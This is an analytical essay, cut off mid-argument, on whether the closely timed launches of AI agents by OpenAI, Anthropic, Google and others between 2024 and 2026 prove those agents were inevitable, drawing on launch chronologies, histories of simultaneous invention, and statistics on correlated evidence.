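# Do simultaneous agent launches by frontier AI labs show that AI agents were inevitable?

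## What does the argument from convergence claim?

Between late 2024 and 2026, the leading AI developers all released AI agents, which are systems that operate a computer, write and run code, or carry out research with little supervision. These developers included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and Alibaba and ByteDance in China. The argument from convergence, made by some observers, is that agents were bound to come whatever any single company chose, because rival companies launched them at about the same time. Whether this argument works depends mostly on what "agent" and "inevitable" mean.

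### Agents and chatbots

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a command line, and reacting to the results. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent more briefly as a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

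In *OpenAI Launches Operator*, Mora gives the example of asking Operator, the browser agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025, to book a table for two at seven at a restaurant called Beretta. A plain chatbot only returns text, so it can describe the restaurant, name a booking site and perhaps draft a message to send, but the user still has to make the booking.

Operator works in its own browser. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) describes a cycle in which the model receives a screenshot, reasons about the next step, and clicks, scrolls or types. A new screenshot then starts the next cycle. To book a table for two at seven o'clock, the agent opens OpenTable, the booking site OpenAI used in its demonstration according to TechRadar's *OpenAI's first AI Agent is here*, finds the restaurant, sets the party size and looks for the time. If the next screenshot shows that seven is unavailable,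 the agent changes its next step. OpenAI trained the model to ask before it submits an order and to hand the browser back to the user for passwords and card details, as OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) explains.

Nobody wrote those steps out beforehand. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, uses this to distinguish agents from workflows. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the path in advance, while in an agent, the model chooses its own next step and tool.

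Operator is a computer-use agent, which works through the screen, mouse and keyboard, or through a web browser. A coding agent reads, edits, runs and tests software. Given a bug report, it opens the relevant files, changes a few lines, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again. Frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, make both kinds of agent, as do smaller firms that build on the labs' models.

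An agent product is an agent offered to users or customers, as distinct from a research demonstration or a model's internal properties. The distinction is slightly unclear in some cases. Anthropic (2024) released computer use as a public beta for developers three months before OpenAI released Operator. Willison notes in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”* that users had to run computer use in a software container on their own hardware, whereas OpenAI hosted Operator's browser for them. Both count as agent products because outsiders could use them. Selling a product as an agent does not show that the model has goals of its own.

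### The argument in premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Rival frontier labs launched agent products at nearly the same time.
2. Rivals converge on a product only when they have no real alternative.
3. Therefore agents were inevitable.

The first step is roughly true. On the day Operator came out, Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025) already listed Salesforce, Microsoft and Anthropic as companies with agents on sale or on the way. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, surveyed thirty prominent agents and found that 24 came out or gained major agentic features in 2024 or 2025. But these agents don't represent thirty separate decisions by frontier labs, since thirteen are platforms for automating office work and nearly all run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

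Most of the argument's problems are in its second step, because rivals converge for many reasons, some of them mundane. Willison noticed that OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral all added support for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to outside tools, within eight days in May 2025. We can explain this without supposing that Mistral would have gone out of business if it had waited until the autumn. Anthropic had published the protocol, developers were building tools for it, and supporting it had become worth the effort. If releases this close together can happen without compulsion, releases spread over many months certainly can.

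### What counts as convergence

The industry does not agree on what an agent is, which affects the first premise more than it may seem to. Fortune (2025) reported in March that every company defined the term a little differently. Willison collected 211 definitions on Twitter, which a language model sorted into 13 groups. He singles out OpenAI as the largest source of confusion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, describes agents as systems that do work "independently", its ChatGPT agent operates a web browser, and its Agents SDK is a programmers' kit that fits the tools-in-a-loop definition.

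Investors haven't settled on a definition of "agent" either. In *What Is an AI Agent?* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues, 2025), partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz discuss definitions ranging from a clever prompt on top of a knowledge base to something close to human-level general intelligence. Bornstein suspects that "agent" is just a word for AI applications.

On his reading, practically every AI company has converged, but this means very little. At the other extreme, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, describes an agent as something like an employee or an intern. By that standard, no lab had launched an agent by October 2025, and Karpathy thought the remaining problems would take about a decade to solve. The same two years of launches therefore show either overwhelming convergence or none, depending on how "agent" is defined.

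Staufer and colleagues use a definition that falls between the two. A system must do most of a task without continuous input, be able to make at least three tool calls in pursuit of a high-level goal, be able to change things on a computer as well as converse, and adapt to new tasks. They also applied tests for public reach and availability, and the combined criteria reduced 95 candidates to thirty. They included Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because it can do general work by writing code, but excluded GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, as too narrow. Others might well classify these products differently. Willison, in *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, calls OpenAI's coding agent Codex a general agent "disguised as a tool for programmers", which is a reason to count coding agents and computer-use agents as one kind of product. If they are counted separately, there are two convergences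 to explain, each with its own dates.

### Three strengths of "inevitable"

An outcome is inevitable if it would have happened under any realistic choices. People use the word for at least three different claims about agents, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The mildest version of the argument is that some firm would have built agents. Support for it would come from several capable teams starting without waiting for each other, and from ingredients so widely available that one team's refusal would not have prevented agents. The evidence looks good. Anthropic describes the typical agent as a language model using tools in a loop, and says the implementation is often straightforward. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant by the developer Peter Steinberger, went from its first code in November 2025 to 196,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub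 in under three months, according to Willison. However, Steinberger was using models that others had already trained. His success is good evidence that agents are easy to build once suitable models exist, but much weaker evidence that companies were bound to train such models.

A stronger claim, competitive necessity, is that every leading lab had to launch because a lab without an agent would lose so much to its rivals that it had no other viable choice. Evidence for it would be a lab that launched late or not at all and was harmed, for example by losing customers or investors, along with some reason to think the lack of an agent caused the harm rather than, say, a weaker model. Internal forecasts would also help, although they would show what managers feared, and managers can be wrong. Convergence makes this claim harder to test, because if every lab has launched, there is no lab that stayed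 out to examine, and the size of the loss can only be guessed.

The boldest claim is that no agreement or law could have prevented agents. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) takes a position close to this about agents that replace human workers outright. Launch dates provide little evidence either way, because firms under no restriction would be expected to launch their products whether or not a restriction could have worked. The relevant evidence is about attempts at restraint: whether labs could check one another's promises, whether a rule in one country merely moved the work to another, and how long any delay lasted. Competitive necessity doesn't establish the claim either. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) maintains that competition between labs and between countries selects for more agentic systems, but it also questions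 whether that path is wise and proposes an alternative. These positions are consistent because a rule that binds all labs may still overcome a pressure that no lab can resist alone.

### Rival explanations

Competitive necessity is one of at least five explanations for the launches. A second is a common technical cause, in which models everywhere became good enough at planning and using tools, so labs acted alike without copying. A third is herding, in which firms follow one another's decisions instead of their own information or judgement. In an information cascade, the extreme case, later firms follow earlier choices regardless of what they privately know, so the tenth launch adds no evidence to the first few. A fourth is investor narrative, in which a shared story about "the year of the agent" brought money and attention to companies that fitted it. The fifth is imitation, in which a firm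 copies a particular firm, either because that firm seems to know something (information-based imitation) or to avoid falling behind it (rivalry-based imitation). Unlike herding, which is mainly about whether to enter a market at all, imitation is about whose product to copy.

These explanations predict somewhat different things.

| Explanation | Timing of launches | Form of the products | Reaction to failure |
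|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive necessity | Labs follow once a rival's agent wins customers or plainly threatens to; late labs lose ground | Whatever customers switch for; designs may differ | Labs keep rebuilding, because staying out costs more than a poor product |
| Common technical cause | Launches bunch soon after models become capable enough, even at labs unaware of each other's plans | The same basic loop with independent details | Labs hit the same technical limits and return when models improve |
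| Herding | Each launch makes the next likelier, whatever the later lab's own tests showed | The same broad category, with little fitting to the lab's own customers | Fragile: one prominent retreat can set off several |
| Investor narrative | Announcements gather around funding rounds, financial results and conferences | One label spread over dissimilar products | Labs rename and relaunch while money flows, then cut back together |
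| Imitation | A lag behind one particular rival, long enough to build a copy | Close resemblance, including in arbitrary details | Copiers drop the product when the firm they copied drops it |

The evidence often fits more than one of these explanations, as the timing of agents shows. Anthropic attributes their arrival to models that had matured in reasoning, planning, reliable tool use and recovery from errors, which is the technical explanation. But Staufer and colleagues observe that underlying models such as GPT-4 are older than the surge of agents in late 2024 and 2025, and they distinguish a model's capability from its packaging as a product. The delay is compatible with the other explanations, but it may also just mean that the older models were not good enough. In January 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model scored 38.1 percent on OSWorld, a test of tasks across a whole computer,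 compared with 22.0 percent for the previous best result and 72.4 percent for people.

OpenAI also launched Operator early, at a 38.1 percent success rate. The demonstrations give little sign that customers were already leaving labs that had no agent. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) remarked that every task OpenAI showed was easy to do without one. A defender of competitive necessity can reply that labs were competing for the customers they expected to have two years later. That may be right, but the necessity then depends on a forecast. The reason OpenAI gave was that a limited release would let it learn from users, which fits several rows of the table.

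Similarity of form is even harder to interpret. Any two agents built as a model in a loop will have similar internals, so a shared loop is weak evidence of copying. A shared arbitrary detail would be stronger evidence. The label "agent" can also spread for commercial reasons. Appenzeller and colleagues describe start-ups that price software against a salary, offering an "agent" at $30,000 a year in place of a worker who earns $50,000, and Appenzeller wonders how much of the debate over the term comes down to marketing and pricing.

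The explanations probably combined. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It*, attributes the labs' pursuit of agents to business sense, user demand and investor excitement. Better models might explain why agents became feasible in late 2024, fear of a rival might explain why a given lab hurried, and investor excitement might explain why so many different products were called agents. The mix matters because removing each cause would have required a different change. If better models account for nearly everything, delaying agents would have meant delaying the models. If fear of a rival set the pace, an enforceable promise of restraint from that rival might have been enough to slow it.

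## Which agent products appeared, and in what order?

Whether the launches were close enough to call simultaneous depends on what counts as a launch, because AI companies usually release agents in stages. The press may first report that a product exists. The company then opens a preview to a small group, and a general release follows months later, if at all.

Agents in the same announcement can be at different stages of release. In December 2024, Google's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* presented three agents. Gemini Advanced subscribers could use Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, that day. Project Mariner, a browser agent, was available only to "trusted testers", and Jules, a coding agent, was still an experiment. A timeline that lists all three as launched that month would be wrong about Project Mariner and Jules.

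### Forerunners

The idea of an agent was public well before this wave. In December 2021, OpenAI published WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions using a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages. OpenAI presented it as research and didn't sell it.

Adept, a start-up whose founders came from Google and OpenAI, demonstrated a model called ACT-1 in September 2022. A Chrome extension let the model observe a web page and click, type and scroll, so a user could describe the house they wanted and the model would fill in the search on a property site. Operator did much the same thing 28 months later. Adept never made ACT-1 widely available, and Amazon hired several of the company's founders in 2024.

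OpenAI introduced ChatGPT plugins in March 2023. These let ChatGPT call outside services, including OpenTable and the grocery company Instacart, through connections those companies had built for it. A week later came AutoGPT, an open-source program by the developer Toran Bruce Richards. It ran GPT-4 in a loop to break a goal into smaller tasks and work through them, but it often got stuck repeating itself. OpenAI shut the plugins down in April 2024 and later listed OpenTable and Instacart as partners for Operator, which used their ordinary websites instead.

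Start-ups also brought coding agents to market before the frontier labs did. In March 2024, Cognition presented Devin, which it called an AI software engineer. Devin had its own command line, code editor and browser, and Cognition opened it to paying teams that December. Cursor had been selling an AI coding tool since 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *The trillion dollar race to automate our entire lives*, although it began as an aid to programmers, not an agent. When Anthropic announced computer use, it named Replit among the early testers. Replit wanted the capability for a product already called Replit Agent.

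### The launches by family

The table covers the main agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, grouped by what they do. It leaves out Chinese companies, which launched agents over the same two years. The "first public report" column gives the company's own announcement unless a press report is known to have come before it. A dash marks a stage without a confirmed date.

| Family | Product | First public report | Preview | General release | Later fate |
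|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Anthropic computer use | 22 Oct 2024 | 22 Oct 2024, public beta for developers | – | Continued in later Claude models |
| | Google Project Mariner | By Nov 2024, press | 11 Dec 2024, trusted testers; May 2025, top-tier US subscribers | None | Closed 4 May 2026 |
| | OpenAI Operator | Nov 2024, press | 23 Jan 2025, US Pro subscribers | None under this name | Became part of ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
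| | ChatGPT agent | 23 Jan 2025, as a plan | – | 17 July 2025, Pro, Plus and Team plans | Gone by Sept 2026; users sent to ChatGPT Work |
| Coding | Google Jules | 11 Dec 2024 | 11 Dec 2024, experiment; May 2025, public beta | Aug 2025 | – |
| | Claude Code | 24 Feb 2025 | 24 Feb 2025, limited preview | May 2025 | Open to users' own modifications from Oct 2026 |
| | OpenAI Codex CLI | Apr 2025 | – | Apr 2025, open source | – |
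| | OpenAI Codex | May 2025 | May 2025 | Oct 2025 | Desktop app merged with ChatGPT's, July 2026 |
| | Gemini CLI | June 2025 | June 2025, open source | – | – |
| Research | Gemini Deep Research | 11 Dec 2024 | – | 11 Dec 2024, paying subscribers | Opened to free users, Mar 2025 |
| | OpenAI deep research | Feb 2025 | – | Feb 2025, Pro subscribers | Also part of ChatGPT agent from July 2025 |
| | Anthropic Research | Apr 2025 | Apr 2025, some paid plans | – | – |
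| General work | Claude Cowork | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026 | – | – |
| | ChatGPT Work | Mar 2026, as a "super app" | – | From 9 July 2026, by plan | Joined by "dots", Sept 2026 |
| | Google Gemini Agent (Workspace) | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 Oct 2026, private preview | – | – |

Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) claimed that Claude was the first frontier model to offer computer use in public beta, and warned that it was "at times cumbersome and error-prone". Six companies, including Canva and DoorDash, were already trying it.

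The press reported on Google's and OpenAI's browser agents before either company announced its agent. The technology site Beebom said in December 2024 that it had reported on Google's agent a month earlier, and the press also wrote about OpenAI's Operator in November. Anyone following the industry could therefore have known about all three agents by the end of November.

The date of Google's entry depends on whether one counts the announcement of its agent, Project Mariner, or its release to subscribers. Demis Hassabis's *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (2024), on Google's New Zealand site, dates the announcement to 12 December 2024, which was still the 11th in California. Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026) puts Mariner's debut at I/O, Google's developer conference, in May 2025, when Google opened it to subscribers on its most expensive plan.

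The tightest cluster came in the week of Operator, with three announcements in two days. That Wednesday, according to Platformer's *OpenAI launches its agent*, Google announced that Gemini on phones could carry out a task across several apps. The next day, the search start-up Perplexity announced a similar agent for Android, and OpenAI announced Operator. Google's and Perplexity's products were phone assistants, and only Operator was an agent with its own browser.

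At first, only Pro subscribers in the United States could use Operator. Most of OpenAI's other paying customers waited until July, when OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) announced a single product that combined Operator's browser with deep research, a command line and connections to services such as Gmail. OpenAI explained that people had been giving Operator many questions better suited to deep research. OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT agent* (2025), date access for the Enterprise and Edu plans to 8 August.

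Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* introduced Claude Code as the company's first "agentic coding tool", in a limited preview. Willison (2025), in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, dates this to 24 February. OpenAI released Codex CLI, which runs in a programmer's own command line, in April, and Codex, which works in the cloud, on 16 May. Google opened Jules to the public at I/O on 20 May, and Anthropic made Claude Code generally available at its developer conference on 22 May. These last three releases fell within a week but were at different stages. Codex was a new preview, Jules was moving from a closed test to an open one, and Claude Code was leaving a three-month preview.

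OpenAI released a research agent called deep research in February 2025, less than eight weeks after Google released a product of the same name. Perplexity released its own Deep Research that month, and Anthropic followed in April with a feature called Research.

General work agents came later and more slowly. Anthropic previewed Cowork, for people who don't write code, in January 2026. In April, OpenAI introduced agents that a team could build once and share (*Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT*, 2026). ChatGPT Work followed in July. It can gather material from a user's apps, produce documents and spreadsheets, and work on a project for hours, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). The July launch was no surprise to OpenAI's rivals, because the company had been working publicly since early March on an app to combine ChatGPT, Codex and its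 browser, according to Engadget's *OpenAI releases a new ChatGPT tool for all things work related*.

OpenAI then added "dots" on 29 September. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describes a dot as an agent that has its own cloud computer and keeps working between conversations. By 13 November, dots could also make purchases for some American subscribers if the user approved each payment, according to the Filipino edition of the notes, *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026).

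Google's path is harder to follow, because the company kept launching work agents under new names. 凤凰网's *请来Claude老祖，谷歌能借Agent翻身吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site known in English as Phoenix, traces the series:

- Agentspace, in December 2024, let employees search company data and create agents.
- Workspace Flows, in April 2025, turned plain-language instructions into automated workflows.
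- Gemini Enterprise absorbed Agentspace in October 2025.
- Gemini Spark, a personal agent, appeared at I/O in May 2026 and attracted little attention.

Google Cloud presented Gemini Agent on 8 October 2026. If a user asks it to set up a meeting with the people who ran the last event, it searches emails, chats and calendars to identify them, checks when they are free and writes to them. It can also take on a standing role, with its own email account and an entry in the company directory. For difficult tasks it can use Anthropic's Claude as well as Google's models. The name had appeared in May, when Digital Trends reported that Google was moving Mariner's technology into something called Gemini Agent, but the October version is a separate launch. As of 11 October, only selected customers could try it.

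### How far apart were the launches?

For each family, the next table shows how long after the first company the second and third followed, based on the date each company first announced a preview or release.

| Family | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | Anthropic, Oct 2024 | Google, 7 weeks later | OpenAI, 13 weeks later |
| Coding | Google, Dec 2024 | Anthropic, 11 weeks later | OpenAI, 18 weeks later |
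| Research | Google, Dec 2024 | OpenAI, 8 weeks later | Anthropic, 18 weeks later |
| General work | Anthropic, Jan 2026 | OpenAI, 6 months later | Google, 9 months later |

The three companies' "simultaneous" launches spanned three to four months in each of the first three families and most of a year in the fourth.

These figures overstate how simultaneous the launches were, because they count a closed test the same as a product on sale. Google's closed test of Mariner came seven weeks after Anthropic's public beta of computer use, but people outside Google's group of testers could not use Mariner until seven months after that beta. Subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's cheaper plan, got a computer-use agent nearly nine months after Anthropic's beta. The three main coding agents reached general release over four and a half months, with Claude Code in May 2025, Jules in August and Codex in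 October.

The order of the coding agents also depends on which date is used. Jules comes first only if it is dated from December 2024, when Google announced it as an experiment. If each agent is dated from its first preview beyond selected testers, Claude Code comes first, Codex CLI comes seven weeks later, and Jules comes twelve weeks after Claude Code.

The general work family is even more sensitive to definitions. The nine-month lag is based on counting Gemini Agent as Google's entry, but counting Gemini Spark instead would reduce it to about four months. Counting workspace agents as OpenAI's entry would likewise halve its lag to about three months. ChatGPT agent could already edit spreadsheets and make slides in July 2025, so it could reasonably count as the first general work agent, which would put OpenAI six months ahead of Anthropic. If Agentspace qualifies, Google was first, thirteen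 months ahead of Anthropic.

The interval is longer if start-ups are included. Cognition presented Devin more than eleven months before Anthropic previewed Claude Code and thirteen months before OpenAI released Codex CLI. Counting Devin, coding agents arrived over more than a year, although they seem to have arrived almost together if we look only at that week in May 2025. For the frontier labs alone, a few months is the fairest description of the interval for the first three families.

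No company led throughout. By date of announcement, Google was first in two of the four families and second in another, although the 凤凰网 article asks why it is always a step behind. The article's actual complaint is that none of Google's agents became well known, which is different from being late. OpenAI's launches drew a great deal of attention, but by the table's count it was not first in any family.

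### Late, absent and withdrawn products

By the autumn of 2026, three of the four computer-use products in the chronology no longer existed under their original names. OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent after less than six months and later closed Operator's website. Google ended Mariner after about seventeen months, although Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) reported that many of its features were moving into other Gemini products. ChatGPT agent lasted roughly a year, and its help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, now directs people to ChatGPT Work.

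OpenAI also withdrew Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. Atlas launched in October 2025, and OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* set 9 August 2026 as its last day. TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year* (2026) reported that the browser was moving into the new ChatGPT desktop app.

After each of these withdrawals, the company stayed in the agent market by moving the technology into a successor, but the successors weren't always equivalent. In *Agent mode menu disappeared after recent performance issues (Plus plan)*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one customer complained that ChatGPT Work could open LinkedIn but couldn't let the user take over the browser to log in, as the old agent had. That is one person's experience, but it describes the loss of a feature OpenAI had advertised since Operator.

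Several large companies were late. Meta had no counterpart to Operator or Claude Code in the first months of 2025. Willison noted that February that Mistral and Meta's Llama were the only big model families still without an official reasoning model, one trained to work through a problem before answering. By October 2026, Meta had an agent called Muse, which shops, sends email and arranges trips from its own cloud computer. 凤凰网 ranked it among the year's most closely watched personal agents. Elon Musk's xAI was also promoting an agent by then, Grok Bot. Musk had just announced that it would choose among several companies' models, including Claude.

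Microsoft and Amazon are harder to place in this order. Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to office software early, but 凤凰网 argues that it never combined the scattered features into one product. Whether Amazon was late depends on the product. It took a long time to release Alexa+, its rebuilt voice assistant, but it gave developers a preview of Nova Act, a kit for building browser agents, in March 2025, two months after Operator.

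Among large technology companies, Apple came closest to staying out, but because of delays rather than a decision to do without an agent. In June 2024, before any of the three labs had launched a computer-use agent, it announced that a more personal Siri would be able to act across a user's apps. It then postponed the product repeatedly and released a major upgrade only in 2026, still as a preview. Apple also isn't usually counted among the frontier labs.

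## How much can simultaneous launches prove?

The AI labs launched agents only a few months apart, but they knew a good deal about each other's plans, so the timing is weak evidence that agents were inevitable. The history of technology has many cases of two people inventing the same thing at about the same time, and these count as evidence of inevitability only if the inventors worked independently.

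### The case for inevitability

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, make a strong version of the historical argument in their October 2025 essay, *The future of AI is already written*. They reject the idea that we can choose between agents that automate entire jobs and tools that only help people do them. They believe someone will build the agents regardless, so the only real decision is whether to hurry or to wait for others. They compare humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, and say barriers can slow the stream but not stop it.

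Most of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is historical. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found a way to make aluminium by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor intended to apply for a patent. Barnett and colleagues infer that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

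Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, Aztec and Spanish societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, cities on rectangular grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

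This history suggests at most that somebody would invent agents. Barnett and colleagues add an economic argument that agents would displace tools. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room to clean it, so the number of people limits the number of clean rooms, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. Barnett and colleagues expect the same of almost every job in the long run, although they accept that AI will mostly assist workers while its abilities are limited.

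They restrict the claim to technologies that offer quick and overwhelming advantages. Governments could restrict nuclear power because they could use coal and gas instead, but nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They argue that human cloning is only an apparent counterexample, because it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage and only one generation has passed since it became feasible.

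Barnett and colleagues have a commercial interest in this conclusion. Mechanize needs engineers willing to work on automation, and the essay ends with an invitation to join the company. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but readers have reason to check which examples it includes.

### Merton and Kelly

The argument is much older than AI. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber made a version of it in 1917. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases "multiples". Barnett and colleagues quote his view that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. The University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his bolder claim that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples.

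Merton was more cautious about inevitability than these quotations suggest. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he warned that discoveries are inevitable only under "still poorly identified" conditions. Historians know who solved a problem but usually don't know how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many people must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely. Merton thought that if funders cut the number of people working on a problem, its solution might stop being inevitable, at least for a time.

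His warning applies to agents. The launches show that the teams and money devoted to agents by 2024 were enough to produce them, but they don't show how much less would have been enough, or that companies had to spend so much on agents.

In *Convergence*, a chapter of his book *What Technology Wants* (2010), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues at greater length that the general idea of an invention is inevitable but its particular form is not. For example, historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their bulbs differed in the shape of the filament, the wiring and the base.

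Kelly's best example of independent work comes from the Second World War, when secrecy kept nuclear research teams apart. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each worked out the four-factor formula, which engineers use to calculate the critical mass for a chain reaction. Four of the teams largely ignored it as theory. Two built it into their experiments, and one of those made a bomb. Similarly, many labs could discover that a model can use tools in a loop without all of them having to sell such a model as a product.

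Kelly also compares 53 prehistoric inventions that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia and a region covering east Asia and Australia. They appeared in a very similar order, with a correlation of 0.93 across the three regions and 0.85 when he added the Americas. However, the list contains only inventions that appeared in all three regions, so it can show that recurring inventions tend to come in the same order, but not that most inventions recur. Kelly accepts that indisputable proof of inevitability would require running history again.

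### Did the inventors know of each other?

Two inventors provide two pieces of evidence only if neither influenced the other. For example, the chemist Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and later scientists made them again without knowing of his work. Hall and Héroult also seem not to have known of each other's work. It is less clear whether the other famous pairs worked independently.

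Accounts of the jet engine's invention disagree about how much von Ohain knew of earlier work, including Whittle's. The National Academies' *Memorial Tributes* (2002) describes the two engine tests as "totally unknown to each other". But The Guardian (1998) reported that von Ohain certainly knew of Whittle's work before 1939, although both men later agreed that they had worked independently. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Converging Paths of Whittle and von Ohain*, von Ohain was aware of other people's attempts to patent a jet engine but didn't draw on them. An article from IMechE, Britain's professional body for mechanical engineers, says that details of Whittle's patent had reached the University of Göttingen shortly before von Ohain began studying there in 1932. The date of von Ohain's first test is also uncertain. He put it in March 1937, a month before Whittle's, but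 his employer, Ernst Heinkel, put it in September.

The telephone, which Hounshell (1981) calls a classic case of simultaneous invention, is a still weaker example of independence. By 1874 Bell and Gray were already competing to build a harmonic telegraph, which sent musical tones along a wire. Accusations of espionage, plagiarism and bribery followed their telephone filings. Barnett and colleagues report that on the day both filed, the patent office recorded Bell's application fifth and Gray's caveat thirty-ninth, but Kelly says Gray filed three hours before Bell. The Library of Congress's *inventing telephones at the centennial* describes the story of a single inventor as largely a product of later legal battles over Bell's patent. As competitors who knew of each other, Bell and Gray resemble AI labs much more than Hall and Héroult do.

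People can also arrive at the same idea because they drew on the same source. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both came to natural selection after reading Thomas Malthus's book on population. Neither copied the other, but without Malthus they might not have reached the theory at the same time.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested Merton's idea on a much larger scale. They selected 12,564 influential papers that later researchers tended to cite without citing the earlier work behind them. They counted several of these papers as a multiple discovery if the papers displaced the same earlier work.

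If many people work independently and each has a small chance of success, the number of discoverers per discovery should follow a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for rare chance events. Large groups of discoverers would be very unusual. The psychologist Dean Simonton found this pattern in an earlier collection of 1,546 cases, which Kelly cites. But Li and colleagues found more large groups than chance would produce, both in their own data and in three other datasets. They conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent, though they still consider breakthroughs inevitable.

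This result has limits, because large groups could form without copying if some problems attract more researchers. Citations also can't establish who knew what. James Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Rosalind Franklin's laboratory before he and Francis Crick built their model of DNA, yet Li and colleagues write that Franklin and Raymond Gosling independently proposed the double-helix structure in 1953, the same year as Watson and Crick.

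AI labs are less isolated than most of these inventors were. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could all have known about one another's computer-use agents by the end of November 2024. A lab may still have started work before it heard about its rivals' projects, but we can't tell this from launch dates.

Scientists often drop a problem when somebody else announces the answer, as the mathematician Jacques Hadamard admitted doing. Merton thought that many potential independent discoveries disappear this way, so historical records probably undercount them. A company that hears about a rival's product, by contrast, has good reason to speed up its own, so lists of product launches probably overcount independent discoveries.

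### Galton's problem

Anthropologists face a similar difficulty, known as Galton's problem. In 1888, Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies and drew conclusions from which customs occurred together. The statistician Francis Galton objected that some societies might have borrowed their customs from others or inherited them from a common ancestor. If ten villages took a custom from the same neighbour, they are closer to one independent case than to ten.

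A formula gives a rough idea of how much evidence the borrowing removes. Suppose there are n cases and every pair has the same correlation, ρ (the Greek letter rho). A correlation of 0 means that the cases are unrelated, and 1 means that they always agree. Then:

effective number of independent cases = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how uncertain the average is. If each observation has variance σ², the average of n independent observations has variance σ²/n. A positive correlation ρ between observations raises this to σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out. The effective number is how many independent observations would give the same uncertainty. Survey researchers use the same reasoning when they interview several members of one household, who tend to give similar answers.

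For six labs with a correlation (ρ) of 0.7, the denominator is 1 + 5 × 0.7, or 4.5. Six divided by 4.5 is about 1.3, so the six launches provide little more evidence than one. The 0.7 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured ρ for AI labs. The table shows that the result depends heavily on ρ.

| Correlation (ρ) | Six labs count as | Thirty labs count as | Limit for any number of labs |
|---|---|---|---|
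| 0 | 6 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 3 | 4.4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

When labs are closely correlated, a longer list of launches adds very little evidence. At a correlation of 0.7, going from six labs to thirty raises the effective number of independent labs only from 1.3 to 1.4. Even at 0.2, which would be a low figure for direct competitors, six labs count as only three independent ones.

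The formula simplifies by assuming that every pair of labs is equally correlated, but small labs probably pay more attention to OpenAI than to each other. In an information cascade, the later launches would add no evidence.

We also can't tell from the formula why the labs are correlated. Copying would raise ρ, and so would a technical advance that reached every lab at once. The cause matters because if better models made agents easy to build everywhere, it would have been hard to prevent somebody from building one. But the evidence for that would be the improvement in the models, and the number of labs that launched would add little.

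### What convergence does to the odds

Even an exact count of independent launches wouldn't settle why the labs launched. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief in light of evidence, evidence favors one explanation over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first than under the second.

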